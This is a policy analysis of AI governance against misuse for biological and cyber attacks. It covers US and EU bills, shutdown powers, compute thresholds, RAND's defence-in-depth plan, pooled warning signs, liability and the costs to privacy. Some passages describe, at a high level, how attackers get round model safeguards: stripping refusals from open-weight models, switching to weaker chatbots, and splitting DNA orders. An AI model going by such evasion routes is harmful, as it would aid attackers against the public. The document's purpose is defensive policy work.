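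Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from an official who acts on weak evidence or for political reasons. Anthropic has faced this problem. In 2026, the government used an export control directive to suspend access to two of its models. But evidence on biological uplift is slow and imprecise, so a judge who demanded firm proof would rarely get it in time. The FRONTIER Act would let the government act first and defend its decision afterwards, which is safer if the danger is real but more expensive if it is not. Both proposals would bar other parts of the federal government from suspending a model on these grounds.

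Other proposals would intervene more directly. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. These orders could range from reducing a model's capabilities to a full shutdown, and companies would have to preserve records for investigators, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. An older Senate bill would require Energy Department approval before release. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, urged lawmakers to combine such checks with reports of harm after release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. He and two colleagues had argued in a paper that testing beforehand cannot find every risk.

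On 4 December the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, published its own bill, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. The bill would require independent safety testing before anyone used or released the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Proposed by | Main duties | How the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and others | Published framework, incident reports and audits; verification for the largest developers | Emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce |
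| Draft bill (autumn 2026) | Anthropic | Tests, published plans, incident reports and outside evaluators | Federal court order at the Commerce Department's request |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | Ability to shut models down, incident reports and records | Order from the Department of Homeland Security |
| Senate approval bill (2025) | Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Federal evaluation before release | Energy Department withholds approval |
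| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Sanders (I) and Casar (D) | Pause in advanced development until a new agency exists | Ban written into the law |
| AI Threat Prevention Act (December 2026) | Future of Life Institute | Independent testing before use or release | Ban on the most dangerous systems |

The Sanders–Casar bill mainly concerns AI that escapes human control, but one criterion in its definition of superintelligence is the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation, which some existing models arguably have. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, has proposed a ban on software designed to bypass AI safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The ban could make altered models harder to find on public websites, though it would need an exception for researchers who test safeguards.

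### The fight over state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers existing laws, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, and California's whistleblower protections would probably survive. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws in the same three areas. The Future of Life Institute's description of its bill mentions no such override.

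An earlier and much broader draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have restricted state laws for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said the draft could displace all three frontier laws, but Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that they would survive. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the newspaper that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The FRONTIER Act's override has no end date, so Congress would have to pass another law to restore the states' powers.

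For developers, one national rule is cheaper than three or 50 with different deadlines and definitions. The FRONTIER Act is also stricter than SB 53 on most points. For example, it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and its ordinary penalties of up to $1 million accrue daily. The danger is that Congress could enact a federal standard and then fail to update it, leaving a gap that no state could fill. SB 53 passed in 2025 and Illinois improved on it within ten months, whereas Congress has yet to pass any comparable law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judges it harmful on balance because it displaces so much state law.

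### What the new Congress could pass

The Congress that begins in January 2027 will have Democratic majorities in both houses. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, puts them at 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so if every Democrat voted in favour, four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, or 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Trump opposes binding rules on AI, so a strong bill would probably need enough votes to override a veto.

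Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures, including a duty to protect model weights from foreign theft. He thinks whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports and shutdown powers might also attract large majorities. Legislators could attach money for federal testing to a defence or budget bill, which a president finds hard to veto. They could also question company staff under oath without any new law. Wiblin wants the AI race to slow down and considers these steps insufficient. Better security for weights would still help substantially to prevent misuse, because a hosted model's other safeguards depend on the weights staying secure.

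### Which attacks the laws miss

Almost everything in these laws affects one step of an attack, getting information from an AI model, and the related help an attacker might want while building and testing a weapon. Separate rules on DNA screening cover part of the supply of materials. No AI law provides hospital beds, respirators or repairs to a water company's computers. Incident reports could speed up the response to an attack, since California and Illinois send them to emergency agencies. But if the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private machine, the model's developer would probably have nothing to report.

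The thresholds also leave out many models. A common way to estimate the computing needed for training is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3, the open-weight model behind DeepSeek-R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its main training run therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. Evo 2, the genome model, took about 2 × 10^24. Evo 2 is also too specialised to fit easily into a law about general-purpose models, yet biological design tools may one day help skilled attackers more than chatbots do.

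A high computing threshold spares universities and small companies much paperwork, and in 2025 the largest models were the most obvious source of new dangers. But the computing needed to train a model to a given ability keeps falling. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need another law. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it, so lowering it would require a new act of Congress. The European Commission has more room to respond because it can designate a model that falls below its threshold.

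In practice, these laws also don't reach an attacker who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who alters a model as its new provider only if the changes take more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The attacker may be breaking criminal law, but no AI regulator would know.

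The state laws are harder to enforce against foreign developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that they apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, and so to effectively every major developer in the world. But it is hard to collect a fine from a company with no office, staff or revenue in the United States. Californian and EU laws also won't stop a foreign government's weapons programme from using its own country's models.

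The laws are therefore most effective against lone attackers who rely on well-known hosted models, especially if the law makes a careless developer improve its safeguards. They are less effective against groups that can run their own models, and least effective against states.

### Is transparency a strong enough start?

California's approach grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned from experts after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The report recommended that lawmakers "trust but verify". Companies would decide how to manage risk and disclose what they did, and others would check their claims.

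Supporters of compulsory transparency argue that legislators cannot yet write good detailed rules. If a law had required a particular test in 2024, most models would now pass it, and the law might have kept companies from adopting a better one. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Transparency requirements also place little burden on a careful company, which helps explain why three states passed such laws within a year.

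In November, a little over a year after SB 53 became law, the Carnegie Endowment published an assessment of it, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). *Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave society exposed. It calls SB 53 a critical first step and sees it as a way to produce the evidence that later laws will need. New York and Illinois have already used SB 53 as a model. Three people who worked on the study or advised it have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the reports, so its contributors know the subject well but are not all outsiders.

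Singer and colleagues also say that California still needs more organisations able to evaluate models, fuller reporting of serious incidents to the government, and a plan for AI that automates its own development. The state has yet to settle basic questions such as how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. The public can now compare companies' frameworks and hold companies to them. But much of 2026's most useful evidence on misuse came from sources that SB 53 did not require, including British government tests and Anthropic's voluntary account of its banned users.

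Critics say SB 53 was too weak from the start. It left out SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to fully shut down a model, which opponents had called technically infeasible and a barrier to open models (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*, 2025). It also left out compulsory audits. Winshell attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, 2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly recorded that TechNet, an industry group, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

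Learning from incidents works well when most of them do little harm. Aviation regulators, for example, can study hundreds of near misses for every crash. A catastrophic attack may not follow a smaller one that harms only a few people, so if a law requires reports only after injuries, regulators could get their first important report too late to use it. This is a strong objection to SB 53's definition of an incident, but not to transparency rules in general, which could also cover near misses.

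The case for requiring only transparency has also weakened since 2025. OpenAI has classed one of its own models as Critical for cyberattack, and Anthropic keeps its strongest cyber models from the public. Governments no longer need a disclosure law to learn that some models are dangerous enough that their safeguards should be checked. They still need to know who is trying to misuse these models and how often. The FRONTIER Act would require a report when somebody steals a model's weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. But even that bill does not expressly require a developer to tell the government about a user who seems to be working on a weapon.

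## What a governance response would need

To cover the remaining gaps, a governance response has to combine measures that different companies and agencies control. The most detailed plan for doing this in biology is *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, August 2026).

### RAND's nine measures

The strategy covers only attacks about ten times as large as the Covid-19 pandemic or larger, and it concentrates on preventing a release, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). In RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), lead author Steph Guerra put confirmed Covid deaths at about 7 million. Ten times that is 70 million, more than a million times the casualty threshold in SB 53. Natural pandemics have already reached this size. Guerra cites the 1918 influenza, which killed an estimated 50 to 100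 million people.

Guerra and her colleagues sorted potential attackers into six profiles, from a person or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and life sciences nearly match America's. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, the team next assessed what each type of attacker could do at each step, from the first idea to a finished weapon, and then looked at how much each safeguard would slow them at the main milestones.

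The research found that ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter, while a state programme is easier to deter but hard to disrupt, because it can get round controls on information and materials. The nine measures therefore fall into four groups.

| Group | Measures | Attackers it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Information and tools (three measures) | Limits on access, including safeguards for open-source models, and managed access programmes and platforms for sensitive AI systems | Individuals and groups with few resources |
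| Materials (one) | Wider screening of products and customers for the ingredients of biological weapons | Individuals and groups that depend on commercial suppliers |
| Detection (two) | Real-time monitoring of how people use AI models; sharing of warning signs among companies, agencies and governments | Anyone who uses outside models or suppliers, including attackers who get past the access controls |
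| Deterrence (three) | Early warning; attribution; rapid response to outbreaks | States and well-funded groups |

RAND finds that several measures become less effective if the United States acts alone. Foreign companies can still publish open weights and fill DNA orders that American suppliers refuse, and the firm that sees the warning signs may then have no reason to tell the FBI. An outbreak can also start in a country that cannot detect it early. Stockpiles and hospital capacity lose the least effectiveness, because they protect the country that pays for them whatever other countries do.

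Time is also a constraint, because the most difficult measures in the plan would take more than four years to build. Guerra told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, which leaves some time, but nobody knows how much. RAND's *AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists its funding as RAND's investment income and gifts from several donors, some made on the advice of Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on AI risk. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

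*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a War on the Rocks article by a bioengineer, puts less weight on prevention. It argues that AI tools help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but cannot invent new ones from nothing, so the most important defence is the ability to counter pandemics of viruses that scientists already know. The two positions differ mainly in which defences they would fund first. RAND's narrow scope is a larger limitation, because it leaves out cyberattacks, chemical weapons and biological attacks that kill no more than a few million people.

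### Seven requirements

The gaps in existing safeguards suggest a somewhat broader list of requirements. The table shows a body that could meet each one, using American institutions where the main gap is in American law.

| Requirement | Who could do it | Power needed | What exists already |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum safeguards for every capable developer | CAISI to design the tests, the Commerce Department to enforce them | Require a tested level of protection before release | EU duty to reduce risk; state duties to publish a framework |
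| Outside verification | Licensed evaluators assigned by a regulator | See logs and unreleased models, and publish findings | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI; Illinois audits from 2028 |
| Pooled warning signs | A new clearing house linked to the FBI | Receive reports and ask companies to search their records | Some supplier reports; voluntary exchanges between developers |
| Release timed to defences | CAISI with the health and cybersecurity agencies | Delay general release for a limited period | Managed access, such as Project Glasswing |
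| Power to halt a release | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to a court | Suspend a model at short notice | EU power to order withdrawal; US export controls |
| Steady funding for response | Congress, through a trust fund | Commit money for several years | Mostly yearly budgets |
| Cover across borders | National AI institutes, the World Health Organization and a screening standards body | Agree common tests and make market access depend on them | EU rules; joint British and American tests |

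A minimum standard matters because an attacker refused by one chatbot can try another. The standard would have to depend on what a model can do rather than on the computing power used to train it, since DeepSeek-V3 and Evo 2 both fall below the legal computing thresholds. Developers could fairly object that a government test would soon be out of date and that companies would tune their safeguards to pass it. A regulator can reduce both problems by specifying the attacker instead of the safeguard, as nuclear regulators do. The rule might require that a team with a given skill level and budget be unable to get usable help, and let the developer choose between classifiers, filtered data and vetting. For an open-weight model, this would have to hold even if the team retrained the model first. Some developers would then be unable to publish their weights, a serious drawback that justifies applying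 the rule only to models with clearly dangerous abilities.

Someone independent then has to check that the standard is met in practice. Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* lists a small precedent, SecureBio's review of the unredacted chemical and biological part of an Anthropic risk report. SecureBio calls it the first external review of its kind, but Anthropic chose to allow it. If developers paid into a common fund and a regulator assigned the evaluators, no evaluator would depend on pleasing a client. Few people understand both virology and machine learning, and many of them work for the companies, so a full system could not start immediately. But some of the most useful checks are simple, such as whether a classifier is running on all of a company's traffic.

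Repairs to defences are slow, so a governance response also needs to address when models are released. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) opens with a precedent, Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview. Under a general rule, the developer could name the defences that a new ability threatens, and an agency could confirm that the most urgent repairs are in place before release. But some biological defences take four years to put in place, and rival models may arrive within four months, so a delay is worth imposing only for work that can finish in time. DNA suppliers can install a software update in a few weeks, but no plausible delay would be long enough to equip every school with air filters.

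Companies may refuse to wait, so a government also needs the power to stop a release. Officials could abuse that power, for instance to punish a company that criticised them. A compromise between the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model for perhaps two weeks. Any extension would need a judge's approval. The judge could hear secret evidence, but the Secretary would have to publish the order and as much of the reasoning as is safe. Developers of open-weight models would need to give notice before publication, because an order issued after the weights are public would achieve almost nothing.

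The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has added AI to its technology priorities. Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* reports that the commission wants the United States to invest in disease surveillance, diagnostics, treatments and attribution. Cyber defence also needs steady funding, mainly to pay for repairs at hospitals and water companies. Most of this spending would also be useful against natural epidemics and ordinary ransomware, which gives legislators a reason to spend billions even if an AI-enabled attack never happens.

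International coverage is the hardest requirement to meet. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, has no inspectors, and talks on inspections collapsed in 2001. Governments are even less likely to open their AI laboratories to one another. Some cooperation needs no inspections. RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2025) describes a meeting in Paris in February 2025, where RAND and NTI brought together AI institutes, developers and biosecurity specialists. AI institutes could agree on common tests, and IBBIS, a non-profit in Geneva, already works on common standards for DNA screening. Countries with large markets could admit only the AI models and DNA suppliers that meet such standards. This would put pressure on exporters, but it would not influence a state that builds its own models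 for its weapons programme.

### Why warning signs have to be joined

An attacker who uses several services leaves only part of the evidence with each. Suppose someone asks 12 worrying questions, three to each of four chatbots. Each company reviews an account after five such questions, so none opens a review. The same person orders parts of a DNA sequence from three suppliers, none of which receives enough to recognise it. A clearing house that could connect these records would have all 12 questions and the complete sequence.

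Joining different kinds of evidence also removes many false alarms. Imagine ten attackers in a population of 10 million, each of whom shows three warning signs: a blocked question, a refused DNA order and an unusual purchase of equipment. Suppose that each sign also appears in 0.5% of innocent people. Anyone who looks at a single sign gets a list of about 50,000 people with ten attackers somewhere in it. If the signs occur independently in innocent people, only about one of them will show all three, since

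10,000,000 × 0.005³ ≈ 1.25

In practice the signs would cluster among virologists, just as account flags do. If 500 virologists showed all three signs, attackers would make up only about 2% of the joined list. That is enough to justify a phone call to a laboratory's safety officer, but far from enough to justify an arrest.

Four types of information are worth sharing, and they carry different risks:

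- Methods, such as a new jailbreak or a pattern of requests. Companies can usually describe these without naming anyone.
- Identifiers of accounts that a company has banned after a human review, such as payment details and network addresses.
- Refused or split DNA orders, with the delivery address and enough about the sequence to find the missing parts.
- Failures of a company's own safeguards, including classifiers that somebody forgot to switch on.

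The clearing house's weak point is matching records, because companies identify the same person in different ways. An AI company may have only an email address, while a DNA supplier has a delivery address. If the clearing house can match the records of only three attackers in ten, it will miss the other seven, however good its analysts are. Stronger identity checks for the most sensitive biological tools would improve matching without adding checks for ordinary chatbot users.

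Another approach is to check audit logs before DNA synthesis, one of seven strategies for a layered defence ranked in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026). A design tool would record how the user produced a sequence, and the supplier would check the record before filling the order. This would not require a central database of scientists. But someone who runs an open-source tool at home may have no log, and suppliers could hardly refuse every customer without one, since much legitimate work involves no AI.

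Developers accept part of the case for sharing information. Several leading AI companies support the Frontier Model Forum, whose *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists giving information to governments and other organisations as one way developers can reduce biological misuse. Earlier that year, the forum's members agreed to exchange information on threats and vulnerabilities. The agreement is voluntary and does not cover companies outside the forum, whose safeguards may be the weakest.

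### Privacy, trade secrets and competition law

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and unpublished research. American law limits when an online service may volunteer its users' messages to the government. It makes an exception for emergencies that threaten life, but a slow and ambiguous pattern of questions may not qualify. European data protection law requires a legal basis for sharing personal data and restricts the handling of data about suspected crimes. A statute could permit a narrow kind of report after human review, and require the clearing house to delete any that are not substantiated.

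Trade secrets matter more to DNA customers, because a drug company's order may reveal a product years before its launch. Suppliers can convert short stretches of each sequence into codes and send only the codes to the clearing house for comparison. The clearing house would learn when two orders fit together into something on its list, but would learn nothing about the millions of other orders. This protects secrets well but can miss a sequence redesigned to resemble nothing on the list.

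Competition law forbids rivals from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. If every AI company followed a shared list of banned users, a researcher wrongly on it might lose access to all the good models and sue the companies for an illegal boycott. Sharing details of a jailbreak carries much less legal risk. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to raise competition concerns, and a 2015 statute added an explicit exemption. However, the statute covers threats to computer systems, so it would not obviously apply to a report about a suspicious biologist. It also lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025, when Congress failed to renew it on time.

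A new law could extend the exemption to biological and chemical threats but exclude prices, customers' business plans and anything else rivals might use to limit competition. Each company should also decide separately what to do about a report, which makes a boycott less likely and leaves some chance of correcting a mistaken suspicion.

### Three models for a clearing house

In RAND's view, as summarised by Homeland Security Newswire, pooling needs central infrastructure that no single organisation can provide. It could be run in three ways, based on existing systems in other fields.

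| Model | Who reports | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry centre, as banks use for cyber threats | Members, voluntarily | Fast, and members trust one another | Careless firms need not join |
| Non-profit reporting centre, as for child sexual abuse images | Online services, which must report what they find | Some distance from the police | No duty to look |
| Bank supervision | Banks, which must monitor customers and report suspicious activity | Examiners check that the monitoring works | A flood of weak reports |

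The bank model fits the problem best because it deals with activity that is usually legal. A large cash deposit, like a question about a virus, is suspicious only in context. American banks send their reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the Treasury, and are not allowed to tell the customer. Investigators can also give the network a suspect's name. Thousands of banks then search their own records and must report any match within two weeks. Everyone else's records stay with the banks. An AI clearing house could use the same procedure to ask developers and DNA suppliers about one person without collecting data on all their customers.

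Banking also shows the risk of excessive reporting. Financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or roughly 12,600 a day. A bank can face a heavy fine for failing to file a report but rarely suffers for filing a useless one, so it files too many. An AI clearing house would need to penalise indiscriminate reporting as well as failure to report, and tell companies which of their reports were useful.

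A sensible version would borrow from all three. Companies would exchange jailbreaks quickly, because a cyberattack can begin and end outside government office hours. They would send only reviewed cases to a small public centre staffed by biologists, computer security specialists and investigators. Examiners would visit companies to check their monitoring. Aviation is a better precedent than banking for reporting failures of a company's own safeguards. Pilots report near misses to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report promptly.

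### Liability and insurance

A government could make developers liable for the harm their models help to cause, instead of telling them what to do. Developers know their own systems better than any regulator does, and a company that expects to pay for harm will look for the cheapest effective safeguard. Liability also doesn't require advance agreement on which test to use. It works well when harms are frequent and moderate, as with defective cars.

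Liability works poorly for catastrophes because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs $5 trillion. The expected loss to society is $5 billion a year, but a developer worth $100 billion has an expected loss of at most $100 million a year. A safeguard that costs $500 million a year and halves the risk would save society $2.5 billion a year but the company at most $50 million, so the threat of a lawsuit would not persuade the company to buy it.

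Compulsory insurance can help with smaller losses. Insurers have reason to inspect safeguards and charge careless companies more. But a catastrophe could cost more than insurers can pay. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that Covid-19 would cost the world economy about $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024, far more than the total capital of the companies that insure insurers. Insurers also tend to exclude the worst cases. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its members' cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks.

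American nuclear law spreads the cost of a major accident across the industry. Operators carry $500 million of private insurance for each site and jointly cover larger losses up to about $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about losses beyond that. A similar pool for AI would compensate victims of a serious cyberattack, but it would cover little of the damage from a pandemic. It might also give careful companies a reason to complain about careless ones, since all of them would pay for a disaster.

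Liability is also hard to establish. If an attacker used an altered open-weight model on a private computer, investigators may never learn which model it was. Courts may also decide that the attacker's crime, rather than the developer's carelessness, caused the harm. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts award extra damages in smaller cases to reflect the catastrophe that could have happened. This would give developers a stronger incentive to prevent a disaster, but only if a smaller case of the same kind reaches a court first.

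A levy avoids some of these problems because companies pay before any harm occurs. If the developers of the most capable models had combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a 0.5% levy would raise $500 million a year. That would cover most of the $600 million cost of respirators for 20 million essential workers in the earlier example. A regulator could lower the rate for companies with better safeguards. The levy should supplement public money, because a fund that depended entirely on AI revenue would shrink whenever that revenue fell.

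### Three attackers, two sets of defences

The following judgements assume a biological attack and a fuller set of defences that works reasonably well. They are estimates, since nobody can test whole attacks.

| Attacker | Today | With the fuller set |
|---|---|---|
| Lone person with a hosted model | Probably stopped, often without anyone noticing | Probably stopped earlier and noticed |
| Group with an altered open-weight model | Missed while it gathers information; perhaps noticed later | Still missed at first; probably noticed when it buys materials |
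| State programme | Probably missed before a release | Probably still missed; perhaps deterred, with less damage if not |

The lone person begins with a well-known chatbot. A good classifier blocks the dangerous questions, so the person tries a weaker competitor and may get enough help there to order DNA. One supplier refuses the order, but another may not screen orders at all. Today the laboratory work would most likely stop this person, as it stopped nearly all the novices in the Active Site trial. That difficulty is fortunate, but nobody designed it as a safeguard, and better models could erode it. The person may also remain free and unknown, with time to practise.

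Under the fuller arrangements, the second chatbot would have to meet the same minimum standard as the first, and every supplier would screen orders. More importantly, once a blocked conversation and a refused order were linked, the police would probably visit the person while they still had nothing dangerous. Someone who used false names throughout could avoid this, though a delivery address is hard to fake completely.

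The group downloads a capable model and removes its refusals. No developer sees its questions, and none would under any arrangement that leaves existing copies in circulation. Its front company passes a supplier's customer checks, perhaps after one or two other suppliers refuse it. An informer or an intelligence service may discover the group, but the group's use of AI does not help them do so. A clearing house could notice that one small firm had ordered related sequences from several suppliers and bought equipment that did not suit its stated business. A group patient enough to collect a natural sample and use second-hand machines would leave much less evidence. The number of deaths would then depend on how early the outbreak was detected and on the supply of respirators.

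A state programme has its own laboratories, can make its own DNA and may use its own models. Anthropic noticed state-linked scientists in 2026 only because they chose to use Claude. In the RAND interview *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra suggests that early detection and attribution might slow such a state where model safeguards would not. Its leaders also have to consider that a contagious disease could spread back to their own people. None of this would stop leaders who believed they were about to lose everything.

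A cyberattack would change the results for the first two attackers. Neither would need to order materials, so screening would not help, and pooled reports would have to be shared within minutes. For a lone attacker, the hosted model's safeguards and monitoring would matter more. For a group with an altered open-weight model, the result would depend mostly on whether the hospital or water company had fixed its vulnerable systems or separated them from the rest of its network. Steady funding for this work would achieve more than a clearing house.

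### What the fuller regime would cost

Nearly everyone these measures affect would be innocent. Transformer notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. A system that watched everyone who had earned such a degree in the past decade would cover nearly 100,000 people and might find no attacker. Researchers who expect their questions to be kept in a government file may avoid sensitive subjects, including dangerous viruses, even though vaccine developers depend on that research. Suspicion could also fall more heavily on foreign scientists, especially if analysts treated nationality as a warning sign.

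Limits on data would slow science too. Biologists have traditionally published genetic data for anyone to use. Axios reports that Guerra proposes tiers of access, which would still let legitimate scientists use the datasets most open to misuse. In RAND's interview, she points to human genome data, which researchers already obtain through managed access without abandoning their work. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect. An approved researcher who breaks the rules for genome data harms the people whose privacy those rules protect, whereas a single leak of pathogen data could help attackers for as long as copies existed.

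The administrative burden would depend on how many separate checks a scientist had to pass. If each of five AI companies and ten DNA suppliers ran its own, a small university laboratory might have to pass 15. A single accredited check that all of them accepted would take much less work and make records easier to match. But a wrong refusal would be more damaging, since it could shut a researcher out of all 15 companies. Scientists would need a quick appeal to someone outside the companies, and researchers without an institution would need a way to qualify.

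These measures would concentrate power in a few institutions. The companies with the best models would help decide who may do advanced biology, and would profit from the access they sold. An agency that could halt a model or search for a named user could use those powers against a political opponent or a troublesome journalist. A public body can decide eligibility instead of the companies, and courts can supervise the agency. Legislators could limit the clearing house to biological, chemical and serious cyber threats, have an inspector general publish how often it searched and how often it was wrong, and let its powers expire unless they vote to renew them.

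The clearing house would itself be an attractive target, because its files would list methods for defeating safeguards, gaps in DNA screening and the names of people under suspicion. Keeping most records with the companies would reduce what a thief could take from one place, but it would slow analysts down. That trade-off is probably right for biology, where preparing an attack takes months.

The seven requirements differ in their burdens and risks. Repairs, respirators and outbreak detection intrude on almost nobody. Minimum safeguards and wider DNA screening mainly burden companies and some researchers. Pooled personal data and the power to halt a model are the most open to abuse. A government that doubts the size of the threat could reasonably begin with the defences and screening, and have the clearing house share information about methods and refused orders before allowing any wider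 exchange of information about individuals.
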